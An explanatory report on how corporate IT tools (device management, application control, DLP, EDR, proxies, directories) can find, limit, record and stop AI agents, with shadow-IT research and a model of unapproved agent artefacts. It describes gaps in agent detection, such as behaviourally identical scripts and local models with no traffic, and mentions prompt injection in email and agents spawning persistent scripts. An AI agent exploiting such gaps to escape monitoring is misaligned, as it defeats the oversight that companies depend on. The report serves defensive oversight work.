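# Corporate IT administration as oversight of AI agents at work

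## What do IT administrators control, and what would overseeing an agent require?

Corporate IT administrators run the computers, accounts, networks and software that a company's employees use. They keep an inventory of laptops and phones, install and update programs, decide who may open which files, and deal with missing or malware-infected machines. They do most of this remotely, with software that reaches every *endpoint*, meaning any laptop, desktop or phone that someone uses for work.

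AI agents have only recently begun running on those endpoints. An *AI agent* is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and tools carry them out. It can search a folder, run a command, send an email or change a database record, often under the account of the employee who started it. Products made for supervising agents are also new, and Microsoft put its own, Agent 365, on general sale only in the spring of 2026. Companies therefore do much of this supervision with tools they bought for other reasons.

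### How an agent works

The model receives a request and proposes an action, such as listing the files in a folder. A tool, which is ordinary software outside the model, carries out the action, and the result goes back to the model as text. This loop repeats until the model writes a final answer or someone interrupts it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of how to spot agents on Windows computers, defines an agent by three parts: a connection to a model (over the internet or on the same machine), a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and tools such as a command shell, the file system or a browser. This definition covers both commercial coding assistants and a home-made script of a few dozen lines with no installer or product name.

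Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through this protocol, such as a tool that searches a mailbox or queries a database. Despite its name, the server is often a small program that the agent starts on the same laptop. Some agents also have *hooks*, fixed points in the loop at which another program can inspect an action and block it.

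A *local agent* is one whose actions run on the employee's own computer, even if its model runs elsewhere. It inherits the employee's rights because operating systems such as Windows mostly grant permissions to accounts rather than to individual programs. When an employee starts a program, the system gives the new process the employee's rights, and any process that the program starts normally receives them too. So an agent that an analyst launches can generally open any file the analyst can open and run any program the analyst can run. Microsoft's documentation for its Defender security software describes local agents as running with user-level permissions. Phones, and to a lesser degree Macs, restrict each application separately.

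An agent with *delegated access* acts with the permissions and account of the person using it. An agent can instead have an *agent identity*, a separate account in the company directory. In Microsoft's examples, an agent that helps an employee organise an inbox uses delegated access, while one that sorts support tickets unattended can have its own credentials.

Microsoft's list of local agents that Defender recognises includes command-line programs such as Claude Code, desktop applications, code editors with a built-in agent, editor extensions, and personal assistants such as OpenClaw. A *cloud agent* runs on a provider's or company's servers. GitHub's cloud coding agent, for instance, edits files and runs tests in a remote environment. Canale and Soulis exclude cloud agents from their study because these agents have no footprint on the laptop.

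Agents built into business software are a special case of the cloud agent. They come with a service the company already pays for, such as an office suite or a customer-support system, and work on the data that service already holds. A browser agent reads web pages, clicks and types, often on sites where the employee has already signed in. It is harder to classify because the browser may be on the endpoint while most of the agent's effects are on someone else's server.

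### How many people use agents at work

Survey figures for 2026 run from 8% to 90%, largely because the surveys put different questions to different people.

Software developers have the highest rates of agent use. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July, found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily, counting both local and cloud agents. JetBrains sells such agents. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found a lower rate in April, with 59% of 1,100 mostly technical respondents using agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier. That sample included students, researchers and executives, which may account for much of the gap. The products developers use also change quickly. In JetBrains' data, Claude Code's share of developers rose from 18% in January to 39% by the summer, and OpenAI's Codex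 rose from 3% to 16%.

The best evidence for the wider population comes from random samples, which give much lower figures. In March, the research group Epoch AI (2026) and the pollster Ipsos surveyed 2,021 US adults, and NBC News reported from that poll that 8% of AI users had used an agent in the past week. That figure is old for this subject and includes private use. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), from July, found that 20% of employed adults had AI doing at least one task that they or their team once gave to a coworker or contractor, though some of that work may not involve agents. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 16% of US employees used some form of AI at work daily in August. Gallup's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) found that only 16% of those who use AI at work use it for automation.

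*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion reported scaling up agents, up from 27% the year before. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. In a survey of 11,749 workers by another consulting firm, BCG (2026), 30% said agents were already part of their workflows, up from 13%.

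BCG also found that 52% of respondents had a limited understanding of what agents are, so all self-reported figures deserve some distrust, especially high ones such as the 68% of knowledge workers in Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026). Okta sells software for managing accounts, including those of agents. Agents are probably close to universal among developers and still used by only a minority elsewhere, and large companies seem to be moving fastest.

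### What administrators already have

Large companies typically run some version of seven tools, most of which they bought before agents existed.

*Mobile device management* (MDM) is software, such as Microsoft Intune or Jamf, that enrols devices and sends them settings, applications and restrictions. An enrolled laptop regularly contacts the management service to report its system version, its installed applications and whether its disk is encrypted, and to collect new instructions. Companies adopted MDM as phones and laptops began to leave the office, and a typical use is to lock or erase a lost laptop remotely. MDM can also deliver *managed settings*, which are application settings that an ordinary user cannot override.

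An older Windows mechanism, *Group Policy*, serves some of the same purposes by enforcing settings from the company's directory on the computers joined to it. Each computer fetches its policies at start-up, at sign-in and about every 90 minutes, and stores most of them where ordinary users cannot change them. Microsoft introduced Group Policy with Windows 2000 for offices with many desktop PCs, where careless staff could undo a security setting or break a machine that the help desk had to repair.

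*Application control* is an operating-system rule about which programs may run. When someone starts a program, the system checks the file's publisher signature, cryptographic fingerprint or location on the disk against a list. Strict companies list the programs they allow and block everything else, while others list only the programs they block. Companies use application control mainly to stop malware, and secondarily to keep out unlicensed or unwanted software.

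*Data loss prevention* (DLP) tools recognise sensitive data and log, warn about or block its movement. They recognise it by pattern (such as a sixteen-digit number that passes the arithmetic check for payment cards), by comparison with known documents, or by *sensitivity label*. A sensitivity label is a mark on a file or email, such as "confidential", that other tools use to determine what may be done with it. DLP tools check data at particular exits, such as outgoing emails, browser uploads, USB sticks and printers. Companies bought them mostly to prevent leaks by careless staff, and to a lesser extent to stop departing employees from taking customer lists.

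*Endpoint detection and response* (EDR) is a security sensor on the computer that records processes, files and connections and can block them. For each process, it also records which other process started it and with what command. A central service compares the recorded events with known patterns of attack, and security staff can then end a process or disconnect the machine from the network. Vendors developed EDR to catch intruders who get past antivirus software, often by misusing legitimate programs already on the machine.

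A network proxy forwards web traffic between the company's computers and the internet and blocks certain destinations. Because most of that traffic is encrypted, the proxy can usually read little more than the destination address. To inspect the contents, the company installs its own certificate on those computers, which lets the proxy decrypt the traffic, check it and encrypt it again. Companies originally used these controls to guard against malicious websites and to stop staff visiting forbidden ones.

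The last control is the company directory, the central list of accounts and groups. It checks each sign-in and issues a token that other services accept as proof of identity. Administrators use it to require a second factor, block unmanaged laptops, and close the accounts of people who leave. It is the main defence against someone trying to sign in with a stolen password.

An approved agent is a legitimate program running under a legitimate account, but the employee has not chosen each of its actions, so it does not fit neatly into any of these older problems.

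### The four tasks of oversight

Employees already supervise their own agents to some extent. In the Stack Overflow survey, 60% of respondents blocked agents from making system changes without approval, and 63% of technologists rarely or never let them run entirely on their own. But these are personal habits, which can lapse. To oversee agents, a company needs controls that work regardless of what the employee does. It must be able to find an agent, limit it, record what it does, and stop it.

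To find an agent, administrators need a current list of which agents exist, which machines or services they run on, whose accounts they use, and which MCP servers are attached to them. The list has to include any *shadow agent*, an agent that someone uses for work without the IT department's approval (*shadow IT* is the wider term for any technology used this way). Administrators also have to decide what counts as one agent. Microsoft's Defender treats an agent as a combination of user, device and agent type, so one person running Claude Code in fifteen project folders on one laptop produces a single entry. That works for a software inventory, but someone investigating an incident may need to know which of the fifteen was involved.

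To limit an agent, administrators must decide in advance which files it may read, which programs it may start and which services it may contact, then enforce those limits somewhere that neither the employee nor the agent can change them. The limits will often have to be tighter than the employee's own. For example, a company may let an analyst email customers but want the analyst's agent only to prepare drafts. This rule works only if the software enforcing it can distinguish the agent's actions from the analyst's.

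A useful record would contain the employee's request, the material the agent read, each action it proposed, any human approval, and the result. It would show which actions were the agent's. Neither the agent nor the employee would be able to alter or delete it, and the company would keep it long enough for an investigation months later. Because the record would also capture much of the employee's working day, the company must decide who may see it.

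Stopping an agent can mean blocking a single action before a tool carries it out, which requires a checkpoint inside the agent's loop, such as a hook, or somewhere on the action's path. It can also mean shutting the agent down. An administrator would then have to end its processes, revoke the tokens it uses to reach mail and databases, and cancel anything it has scheduled. A cloud agent has no process on the laptop to end, so the administrator has to go through the provider or the directory. In either case the administrator has little time, because an agent can act much faster than a person can read an alert.

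### An ordinary task, step by step

Suppose an analyst asks a local agent for a report on one customer before a contract renewal. The material is in a shared folder, six months of email and the sales database, and the account manager is waiting for the report. The request is plausible, since in Epoch AI's July survey, 46% of workers who analyse data used AI for at least part of that work.

When the analyst starts the agent, application control checks the program against its list before letting it run, and the EDR sensor records the new process. If the company approved the agent, device management or Group Policy may already have delivered its managed settings. The agent sends the request through the network proxy to a model on a provider's server. If the analyst signs in to the provider with a company account, that also involves the directory.

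The model proposes listing the shared folder and then opening eleven of the files. The file server checks the analyst's permissions, which depend on groups in the directory, and the EDR sensor may record which process opened the files. Some of the files carry a "confidential" label that DLP tools can read. The text of the files then goes through the proxy again to the provider, as the result of the action. DLP can inspect the text if the company has set it up to cover that route.

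To search the email, the agent starts an MCP server, and the EDR sensor records this second process too. The server presents a token from the directory, and the mail service returns the matching messages. Some come from outside the company, and any of these could carry a *prompt injection*, meaning hidden instructions that an agent reads and then follows.

A second MCP server queries the sales database with the analyst's account. The database checks that account's rights, and the EDR sensor can record the connection. But the query text normally appears only in the database's log and in any log the agent keeps.

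The agent then writes the report to the laptop's disk, where the EDR sensor can record the new file, and emails it to the account manager. DLP on the mail system inspects the message and its attachment as it would if the analyst had sent it, and the message goes out under the analyst's name.

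## What does the history of shadow IT show?

Administrators can trace a task like the analyst's only if they know that the agent exists, and companies have a poor record of knowing what software their staff use. Researchers had studied shadow IT for about two decades before agents arrived. Shadow IT mostly consisted of spreadsheets and small databases that departments built for themselves and, later, cloud services that anyone could start using within minutes.

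*Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviews 107 articles and conference papers from 2000 to 2018. It distinguishes shadow IT, which a department runs without telling the IT department, from business-managed IT, which a department runs openly and by agreement. A spreadsheet that starts as shadow IT becomes business-managed IT once the IT department learns of it and lets it stay. Most of the studies use interviews or case studies, and only five use experiments, so the literature explains fairly well why people bypass the IT department but offers weak evidence on how many do.

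The best-known claim about the scale of shadow IT is that chief information officers (CIOs) "vastly" underestimate it. Canale and Soulis quote this as a conclusion of Klotz and colleagues' review, but the review only mentions it in the introduction, citing a 2015 news story. TechCentral.ie (2015) carried the same story, about a study by the network-equipment maker Cisco, under the title *CIOs vastly underestimate extent of shadow IT*. According to Cisco's *Shadow IT and the CIO Dilemma*, IT departments estimated that their companies used 51 cloud services on average, while data from the companies' networks showed 730.

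Those data came from large customers of Cisco's cloud-monitoring service between January 2013 and July 2015. Companies that pay for such a service probably already suspect a problem, and Cisco had products to sell to those that found one. Selection bias could explain part of the fourteenfold gap, but hardly all of it. "Vastly" is probably fair for cloud services at large companies a decade ago, though the exact multiple deserves little weight.

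### Why well-meaning staff go around IT

The two most common causes of shadow IT in the review each appear in 41% of the publications. One is that the official systems do the job badly because they are rigid, complicated or full of wrong data. The other is that the IT department and the rest of the business do not understand each other, so even a small pilot project may require extensive paperwork. About a fifth of the publications cite slow IT departments, where a request can wait a long time behind others with higher priority. And 30% cite the employees themselves, who expect to do their work better with shadow IT and see colleagues using it. Employees who use it tend to be more motivated than colleagues who do not.

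Many employees who use shadow IT do not know they are breaking a rule. In one of the studies in the review, 80% of the employees who violated IT standards were unaware of it. In another, four of nine organisations had no policy that covered shadow IT. Even people who know the rules may judge the risk differently. When researchers interviewed ten IT managers and ten business managers about cloud computing, all the IT managers raised security threats, but only four of the business managers were concerned about them.

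The tools are often useful, too. A third of the publications discuss productivity gains, and one describes a web platform that employees built so that sales representatives could handle construction drawings, order schedules and calculations. Just as many discuss security risks. A tool may also fail when the employees who wrote it leave, because there are typically only one or two of them and they document little of it.

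Klotz and colleagues also report a laboratory experiment in which participants who used a shadow system found the official system no less useful than participants who used only the official one did. People may add an unapproved tool to an approved one they are content with. A good approved agent should therefore reduce the use of shadow agents, but perhaps by less than the IT department hopes.

### What happened to the systems that companies found

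In *Leaving the Shadow* (2020), Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner traced what happened to 27 shadow systems after companies discovered them. They interviewed 29 people, mostly in 2015 and 2016, about systems in 17 organisations headquartered in Germany or Switzerland. The companies kept 12 of the systems running, leaving 8 with the departments that had built them and transferring 4 to IT. They replaced another 11 and shut down the remaining 4 without a successor.

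Companies usually dropped a system when it had both technical faults and problems with the people or suppliers behind it. For example, a recycling firm's subsidiary bought a system for routing its trucks, but the platform soon became outdated and the supplier went bankrupt, so the firm shut the system down. Companies often kept systems that had only one of these two kinds of problem.

The number of users also mattered. Companies discontinued only two of the eight systems that had many users. A mid-sized bank kept a system that delivered market data to its departments, because it worked well and many people depended on it, and put IT in charge of it. If the same holds for agents, a company that waits until an unapproved agent has spread through several departments will find the agent hard to remove.

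Where IT policies were strict, companies moved even sound systems under IT's control and sometimes replaced them. Where policies were loose, departments generally kept the systems that worked well, but companies still dropped faulty ones. Trust between IT and the department also affected how a replacement went. One IT services firm replaced an employee's planning database that had caused serious errors, but kept the employee's knowledge by involving them in building the new system. In other companies the replacement amounted to a hostile takeover, and the distrust remained.

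These proportions may not hold elsewhere. In most cases the researchers heard about a system from one person, and they could study only systems that someone was willing to discuss. The study also doesn't cover systems that no one ever found. Still, it shows that discovery leads to a decision about each system, and that the decision was to remove the system in only about half the cases.

### Unapproved AI

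*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a university survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, is the largest survey of how employees use AI against the rules. It found that 44% of employees had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and that 61% had avoided revealing their use.

According to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page, both figures are shares of the workers who used AI in their jobs, not of the full sample of more than 32,000. They also include people who answered "rarely". The shares fall to 31% and 42% when counting only those who did these things at least sometimes. Someone who avoids revealing their AI use may also only be hiding from a manager that a chatbot drafted a memo, rather than hiding software from IT.

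Other answers in the same survey are more useful to an administrator. Of employees who used AI at work, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. These figures add up to 112%, so at least 12% used both, as the laboratory experiment would suggest. Some 48% had put company information, such as sales or customer data, into a public AI tool, and 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to.

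The consulting firm KPMG helped pay for the survey, but the university team conducted it independently. Its main weakness here is its age. The researchers collected the answers between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, and most of the tools people named were general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT. So the survey is better evidence about how employees treat rules than about agents.

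IBM's yearly breach studies cover only organisations that have suffered a data breach. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 600 of them for IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025). Of these, 63% had no policy for managing AI or preventing shadow AI, and one in five reported a breach involving shadow AI. The next edition, which IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) summarises, covered 602 organisations. According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive's report on that edition, shadow AI played a part in 43% of security incidents, more than double the share a year earlier.

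Every organisation in these studies had a breach, so neither figure measures how likely shadow AI is to cause one at an ordinary company. Some of the increase may also be because investigators have started to look for AI. IBM also sells security products.

The most quoted figure from the 2025 study is $670,000, the extra cost of a breach at organisations with a high level of shadow AI. These organisations may differ from others in many ways, including how carefully they manage the rest of their software. The technology news site VentureBeat (2025) reported that the average breach involving shadow AI cost $4.63 million, which is about 4% more than the $4.44 million average for all breaches.

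Most of the remaining figures come from companies that sell tools for discovering unapproved AI. *Shadow AI is already inside your company* (Adebayo, 2026) cites data from one of them, Reco, in which 80% of AI tools ran without IT oversight and small companies averaged 414 unapproved AI tools per 1,000 employees. Canale and Soulis cite another vendor, which examined nearly 10,000 developer environments and found that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server on their machines. The same vendor estimated that its customers' security programmes detected about a third of the AI their organisations used.

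These companies have the same incentive that Cisco had in 2015, because the more hidden tools they report, the stronger the case for their product. Their figures also depend heavily on what they count as a tool. Adebayo's examples include a browser extension, a meeting assistant, and an AI feature that a marketing manager switches on inside software the company already pays for. Unapproved AI is certainly common, since the university survey also found it to be widespread and was not tied to such a product. But none of these sources gives a reliable count of shadow agents.

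### Do bans work?

In 2023 Samsung banned staff from using generative AI tools after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. The incident explains why a company might choose a ban, but it is poor evidence on whether bans work, because a ban does not measure how many people ignore it.

In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, among employees who use AI, 67% had broken rules where the employer banned generative AI, 56% where it had a policy to guide use, and 33% where it had no policy. The researchers conclude that outright bans may be ineffective.

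That conclusion may be right, but these numbers give it little support. They cover only people who use AI, so they exclude employees who obey a ban on it, and those left under a ban are largely people willing to break it. Employees without a policy also have fewer rules to break. Only about 6% of respondents worked under a ban, and some of their employers may have imposed it because staff were already misusing AI.

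At least a few people do obey bans. In the survey, 27% of employees never used AI at work, and 14% of these, or about 4% of all employees, said that AI tools were not approved or allowed. The survey doesn't show how much higher total use would have been without the bans.

Canale and Soulis cite another study, which modelled company rules for "bring your own AI", where staff choose their own AI tools for work. In this model, prohibition left risk close to its level under the baseline arrangements. The result depends on the parameter values the modellers chose, so it is more an argument about what could happen than a finding about what employees do.

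The older literature is also sceptical of bans. Klotz and colleagues consider a complete prohibition unreasonable, given the benefits of shadow IT. They warn that it would hurt motivation and innovation, and note that employees can get around technical monitoring. They make an exception for critical processes and highly regulated businesses, where some of the studies they reviewed favour a strict ban. But in Cisco's data, healthcare and financial companies, which are highly regulated, had 17 to 20 times more cloud applications than their IT departments estimated, no better than the average across all industries.

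There is still a serious case for strict blocking. Almost all of this evidence concerns written rules, which work only if employees know and follow them. Application control stops a listed program even if the employee has not read the policy, so if most people who break IT rules do so unknowingly, a block would stop many of them. Mistakes with agents can also do more harm, because an agent can fetch files and change records by itself, whereas an employee has to paste text into a chatbot. At a bank or a hospital, one serious error could outweigh a lot of saved time. The study of 27 systems also suggests that a tool is easier to remove before many people depend on it.

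Canale and Soulis reply that blocking without visibility only pushes people towards less visible channels. This is plausible, though they don't measure it, and it is a stronger objection to relying on blocking alone than to blocking itself. A company that blocks unknown agents and offers an approved one gives its staff less reason to look for another channel. None of these studies compared companies that use technical controls to block AI tools with similar companies that don't, and such a comparison would be more informative than another survey of attitudes. For now, a written ban on its own looks weak. Blocking seems easiest to justify for critical systems and where employees have an approved agent that does the same job.

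### Could unapproved agents multiply?

Canale and Soulis argue that agents will make shadow IT grow faster than any earlier technology did. Employees used to adopt tools that someone else had built, but an agent can now build them a small one at almost no cost. The agent can also install packages, start MCP servers and schedule scripts without asking IT. Some of the things it leaves behind can act too, such as an automation that calls a language model and may create more scripts with no person involved.

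Their model follows the stock of unapproved artefacts (scripts, automations, MCP servers and the like) from month to month. For shadow IT before agents, the equation is:

S(next month) = (1 − δ) × S + κ × A

S is the current stock of unapproved tools, A is the number of employees who use them, κ is the number of tools each of these employees acquires per month, and δ is the share of the stock that disappears each month because IT retires them or people abandon them. The number of tools that disappear grows with the stock, so once all N employees have become users, the stock settles at κN/δ.

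With agents, the equation for the stock X becomes:

X(next month) = (1 − δ + σφ) × X + ρ × A

Each agent user now creates ρ artefacts per month, and ρ is much larger than κ. A fraction φ of the artefacts can act on their own, and each of these creates σ new ones per month, so the average artefact produces σφ new ones per month. If σφ is smaller than δ, the stock settles at ρN/(δ − σφ). If σφ is larger than δ, the stock grows exponentially, however few employees the company has.

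Canale and Soulis illustrate this with invented values. Each agent user creates 0.5 artefacts per month, and adoption rises so that half the staff use unapproved agents after seven months and 90% after about two years. Their results imply a σφ of 0.10, so every ten artefacts produce one more each month. The stock grows without limit if only 5% of artefacts disappear each month, but if the company raises that share to 15%, it settles at 0.5/(0.15 − 0.10), or 10 artefacts per employee.

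In a company of 1,000 people, that would mean 10,000 unapproved artefacts. Each month, agent users would add 500 and existing artefacts another 1,000, while 1,500 would disappear. Unless staff abandoned many artefacts themselves, IT would have to find and retire more than a thousand a month to keep the total steady. That total would still be ten times the level Canale and Soulis assume for shadow IT before agents.

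The equation gives the following stocks per employee for a company that starts with none. The last row leaves out self-multiplication altogether.

| New artefacts per existing one, per month | Share that disappears per month | After 2 years | After 5 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5% | 11 | 112 | no limit |
| 0.10 | 15% | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 0 | 5% | 5 | 9 | 10 |

Even if artefacts never multiply by themselves, the ease of creating them is enough to raise the stock to 10 per employee. Only the exponential growth depends on self-multiplication, which is the least certain part of the argument. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, and they do not claim that any organisation is above the threshold today. They cite an analysis of MCP tools in which the share of use going to tools that change something, rather than only read, rose from 27% to 65% in little more than a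 year. This is evidence that agents act more, but not that the things they make go on to make others.

The model is also linear, as they acknowledge. In a real company, limits on employees' attention, the computing budget and the number of tasks worth automating would slow growth at some point, even above the threshold.

The history of shadow IT suggests two further problems with the model. First, it treats an abandoned artefact as gone. That is reasonable for a spreadsheet that nobody opens, but a scheduled agent may keep running after its owner leaves the company, and Adebayo warns about such orphaned agents. Second, the equation does not count unapproved scripts that an approved agent can create. Companies approve some of what they find, as they did with many of the 27 systems, and approval removes an artefact from the unapproved stock.

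Retirement is one of several ways to reduce the stock. Approved alternatives lower the number of people who use shadow agents. Application control, narrower permissions and lists of allowed MCP servers lower the rate at which people and agents create artefacts, and a policy on automations can lower the share that act on their own. In the example, a company could cut the stock from 10 to 5 per employee by halving ρ, by halving σφ, or by raising the monthly retirement from 15% to 20%. The first two can work even on artefacts that IT has never seen, but IT has to find an artefact before it can deliberately retire it.

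## Can administrators find out which agents are running?

Administrators look for local agents by the traces they leave on a computer or network, and some agents leave far more than others. Canale and Soulis compared two on the same Windows laptop. Claude Code left six kinds of trace: a program file in a known location, the command shells (programs that run typed commands) it had started, a connection to its provider's servers, installed packages such as an editor extension, configuration folders, and a dated history of its projects. A short home-made Python script that imitated an agent left only a connection to a model provider and a command shell, both of which last only as long as the script runs.

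### Four ways to look for an agent

The oldest method is a software inventory. Management tools build it from the records that installers leave in the Windows registry and on the disk, and refresh it every few hours. An inventory works well for products installed in the usual way, but it doesn't show whether anyone uses them. It also misses any agent that is only a script, because a script has no installer.

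According to Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune*, Intune's inventory covers only registered desktop programs and Microsoft Store apps, on Windows 10 and 11 computers that belong to both Intune and the company directory. Administrators choose which properties of each app to collect, including an identifier that other Intune policies can use to recognise the app. But an agent isn't always a separate app. It may run inside a code editor or come as a package from npm, a public library of JavaScript software. Claude Code was on Canale and Soulis's laptop in both forms, and a list of registered apps would probably have missed both.

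In network discovery, a proxy or similar service compares the destinations of web traffic with a catalogue of known online services. Microsoft's catalogue lists more than 31,000 applications, with categories for model providers and MCP servers. Applications missing from the catalogue go undetected. The method suits chatbots that people use in a browser, but it is weaker for agents because the log shows a connection to a provider but not the program that opened it. An unapproved script therefore looks the same as an approved application that uses the same provider. The method also misses models that run on the laptop itself, because they produce no outside traffic, and it can miss laptops used at home, which may not use the company's network.

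Microsoft's Global Secure Access avoids some of these limits with a client program on each computer. The client sends internet traffic through Microsoft's inspection service and can trace a connection back to the user, device and process. A preview feature uses this to list agents with their destinations and traffic volumes, but only if the company lets the service decrypt the traffic. Microsoft says the feature classifies agents as managed or shadow depending on whether they have a registered agent identity. An agent that a manager has approved but nobody has registered would probably count as a shadow agent. An agent whose model and tools are all on the laptop would still not appear.

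A third method recognises known agents while they run. A security sensor compares the computer's processes with descriptions of particular products, and reports any match with the user's name. A match is better evidence of use than an inventory entry, but it isn't proof, because some apps run background services even when nobody is using them. Canale and Soulis found such services for Claude Desktop and OpenAI's Codex app when they scanned their laptop as administrator. The method also depends on a list of products, and Canale and Soulis know of no vendor documentation that describes a way to find agents that aren't products.

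The fourth method is continuous EDR records. An EDR sensor or Microsoft's logging tool Sysmon can record processes, connections and internet address look-ups, including which process made each look-up. An analyst can write a rule that reports any process that looks up a model provider and then starts a command shell. This rule could find a home-made agent, even one that runs for only a few seconds. It would need a list of model providers, and it would miss an agent that is installed but idle. The company also has to collect and store a large volume of records from every computer. Canale and Soulis recommend this method as a complement to their own but did not test it.

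### What Microsoft's tools list

Microsoft's products use all four methods, and its documentation describes in fair detail what administrators get. Defender recognises known agents by their activity. Shteinberg (2026), in *The next frontier in endpoint security*, announced a preview on 2 June that covered more than 20 types of agent. Microsoft's *Now generally available*, from 29 October, reported coverage of more than 50 agents and MCP servers on Windows and macOS. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site Dark Reading, gave a figure of 60 types on Windows in November, growing to 65.

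These totals may not all count the same things, but coverage has clearly grown quickly. It needs to, because a product stays hidden until Microsoft adds it to the list. Canale and Soulis had the same problem with their own catalogue, which they designed before the personal agent OpenClaw appeared.

For each agent, Defender's inventory shows the name, version, process, device and user, and when Defender first detected it. According to Microsoft, it also shows the agent's "auto-approve" status, meaning whether the agent may act without asking its user, and the MCP servers in its configuration. The details for a server can include its address or the command that starts it. An administrator can therefore see what the agent could reach, although a configured server may never have run. Security staff can also search these records together with Defender's other data. Shteinberg suggests an alert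 for any new agent with a risky configuration on the computer of someone with privileged access.

Defender's discovery starts automatically on computers that meet its requirements. During the preview, these included a higher-tier licence, a current version of Microsoft's antivirus software in active mode, and an account in Microsoft's commercial cloud rather than a government one. Discovery might therefore not have worked for a company whose main antivirus came from another vendor. The same inventory can include cloud agents from Amazon, Google and Anthropic platforms that the company connects, according to Microsoft's *defender news*.

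The Shadow AI page in the Microsoft 365 admin center shows some of this information to IT administrators rather than security staff. The page covered only OpenClaw when Microsoft (2026) announced it on 1 May. By 25 August, according to Microsoft's documentation, it could detect seven agents: OpenClaw, ChatGPT Desktop, Claude Desktop, Ollama Desktop, Poe Desktop, OpenCode and ZeroClaw, a relative of OpenClaw. It could block only OpenClaw, and only on Windows computers enrolled in Intune.

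The page shows when someone first used each agent, when it was last active, how many devices and users have it, and whether a blocking policy is in place. If the company also runs Global Secure Access, the page shows how many internet addresses the agent contacted and how much data it sent and received. In August the page was still a preview and required Defender, Intune and Microsoft's E5 licence.

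The admin center has since gained a separate view for local agents, which are mostly developers' tools. *Manage And Monitor 40 Local AI Agents In Microsoft 365 Admin Centre* (Nair, 2026) described this view on 24 November. Despite the 40 in its title, the post's table lists 23 agents. The view can detect all 23 and block 7 of them. None of the 23 was among the seven agents listed in August, so the two lists together name 30 agents, 8 of which can be blocked.

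In Nair's table, the agents that administrators can block are Gemini CLI and six extensions for the code editor VS Code. An administrator could therefore block the Claude Code extension in VS Code but not the standalone Claude Code program, even though the same view detects both. To use the view, an organisation had to join a preview programme and have Windows computers enrolled in Intune, but it needed only the cheaper E3 licence.

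### Macs and other vendors

Defender's discovery is the clearest equivalent on macOS, where it has been generally available since October. Intune's app inventory and the blocking on the Shadow AI page are for Windows. Many companies manage their Macs with Jamf, which keeps an inventory of installed applications and lets administrators add scripts that could look for a known agent's folders.

Canale and Soulis point out that macOS and Linux, like Windows, keep lists of processes, connections and installed packages, and that agents also store configuration files in the user's folder on these systems. The record of which programs have run is different on macOS and weaker on Linux. Their detector runs only on Windows, and they have not tested these expectations.

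Other vendors sell discovery tools too. Snyk, which makes security software for developers, has a tool that reads agents' configuration files to find the MCP servers declared there, then checks the descriptions of those servers' tools for hidden instructions. This gives more detail about an agent's connections than a list of products does, but it only works for agents that keep such files.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

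Every method so far relies on a list of names of products or online services. Security software often avoids this by looking for suspicious behaviour, such as a text document starting a command shell. Canale and Soulis argue that an agent can't be identified just by its seemingly recognisable pattern of keeping a connection open to a remote service and running commands between messages.

They divide what a sensor can observe about a running program p into two parts:

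x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β is the program's behaviour, such as which processes it starts and how many connections it opens, and when, and ι is its identity, meaning any name that shows which product or remote service is involved. Two programs a and b are *behavioural twins* if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). A detector f that uses only β must give both the same answer, f(a) = f(b). If a is an agent and b is not, the detector either misses a or raises a false alarm about b.

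For example, an agent might contact a model provider every few seconds and pass commands to a shell. An ordinary automation script could follow exactly the same pattern but contact a public index of software packages instead. Exact matches may be rare, but close ones are common on developers' computers. When npm installs a package, for instance, it downloads files over an encrypted connection and may run the package's installation script in a shell.

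Canale and Soulis call their argument trivial, and its logic is hard to dispute. It is still unclear how often ordinary programs behave enough like an agent to cause false alarms. Their examples are of developers' computers, where such programs run all day. An accountant's laptop probably runs fewer of them, so a simple behavioural rule might work better there.

Canale and Soulis also acknowledge that real agents and real scripts differ in ways that a more sophisticated detector could use. A model's answer typically arrives as a stream of small pieces, and an agent's next command tends to follow the end of that answer. The argument doesn't rule out detecting agents by these behavioural patterns. AgentPrint, a method that Canale and Soulis cite, identified which agent had produced a sample of encrypted traffic with an F1 score of 0.866 (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where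 1 is perfect). But this kind of analysis needs equipment on the network path and a trained model, and it doesn't identify the process or the user. The argument therefore counts against simple rules about processes and connections more than against behavioural detection in general.

### How Canale and Soulis tested the argument

Their own tool, Agent Detector, checks whether any process connected to a known AI service has also started a command shell. It also looks for known products, configuration files and MCP servers. Its catalogue covers 39 tools and has 184 entries for online services. Companies can install it through Intune and have it scan each computer hourly, with each scan taking about 0.15 seconds. It blocks nothing, but it notifies the employee about unapproved agents, whereas Microsoft's scans run silently.

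Windows lists the numerical address at the other end of a connection but not the name of the service. Agent Detector can identify some services, including Anthropic's, because the provider publishes a range of addresses that only its service uses. For others, the tool checks the DNS cache, a temporary record that Windows keeps of recent look-ups, to see which name led to that address.

The test ran on one laptop, the first author's development machine, with a home edition of Windows 11. The test included 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads. Most of the synthetic agents kept a connection open to a real AI service and sent harmless commands to a shell, but they used invalid keys, so no model answered. Others used a local model, started an MCP server or controlled a browser. The AI components were AI software that is not an agent by itself, such as an MCP server running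 alone.

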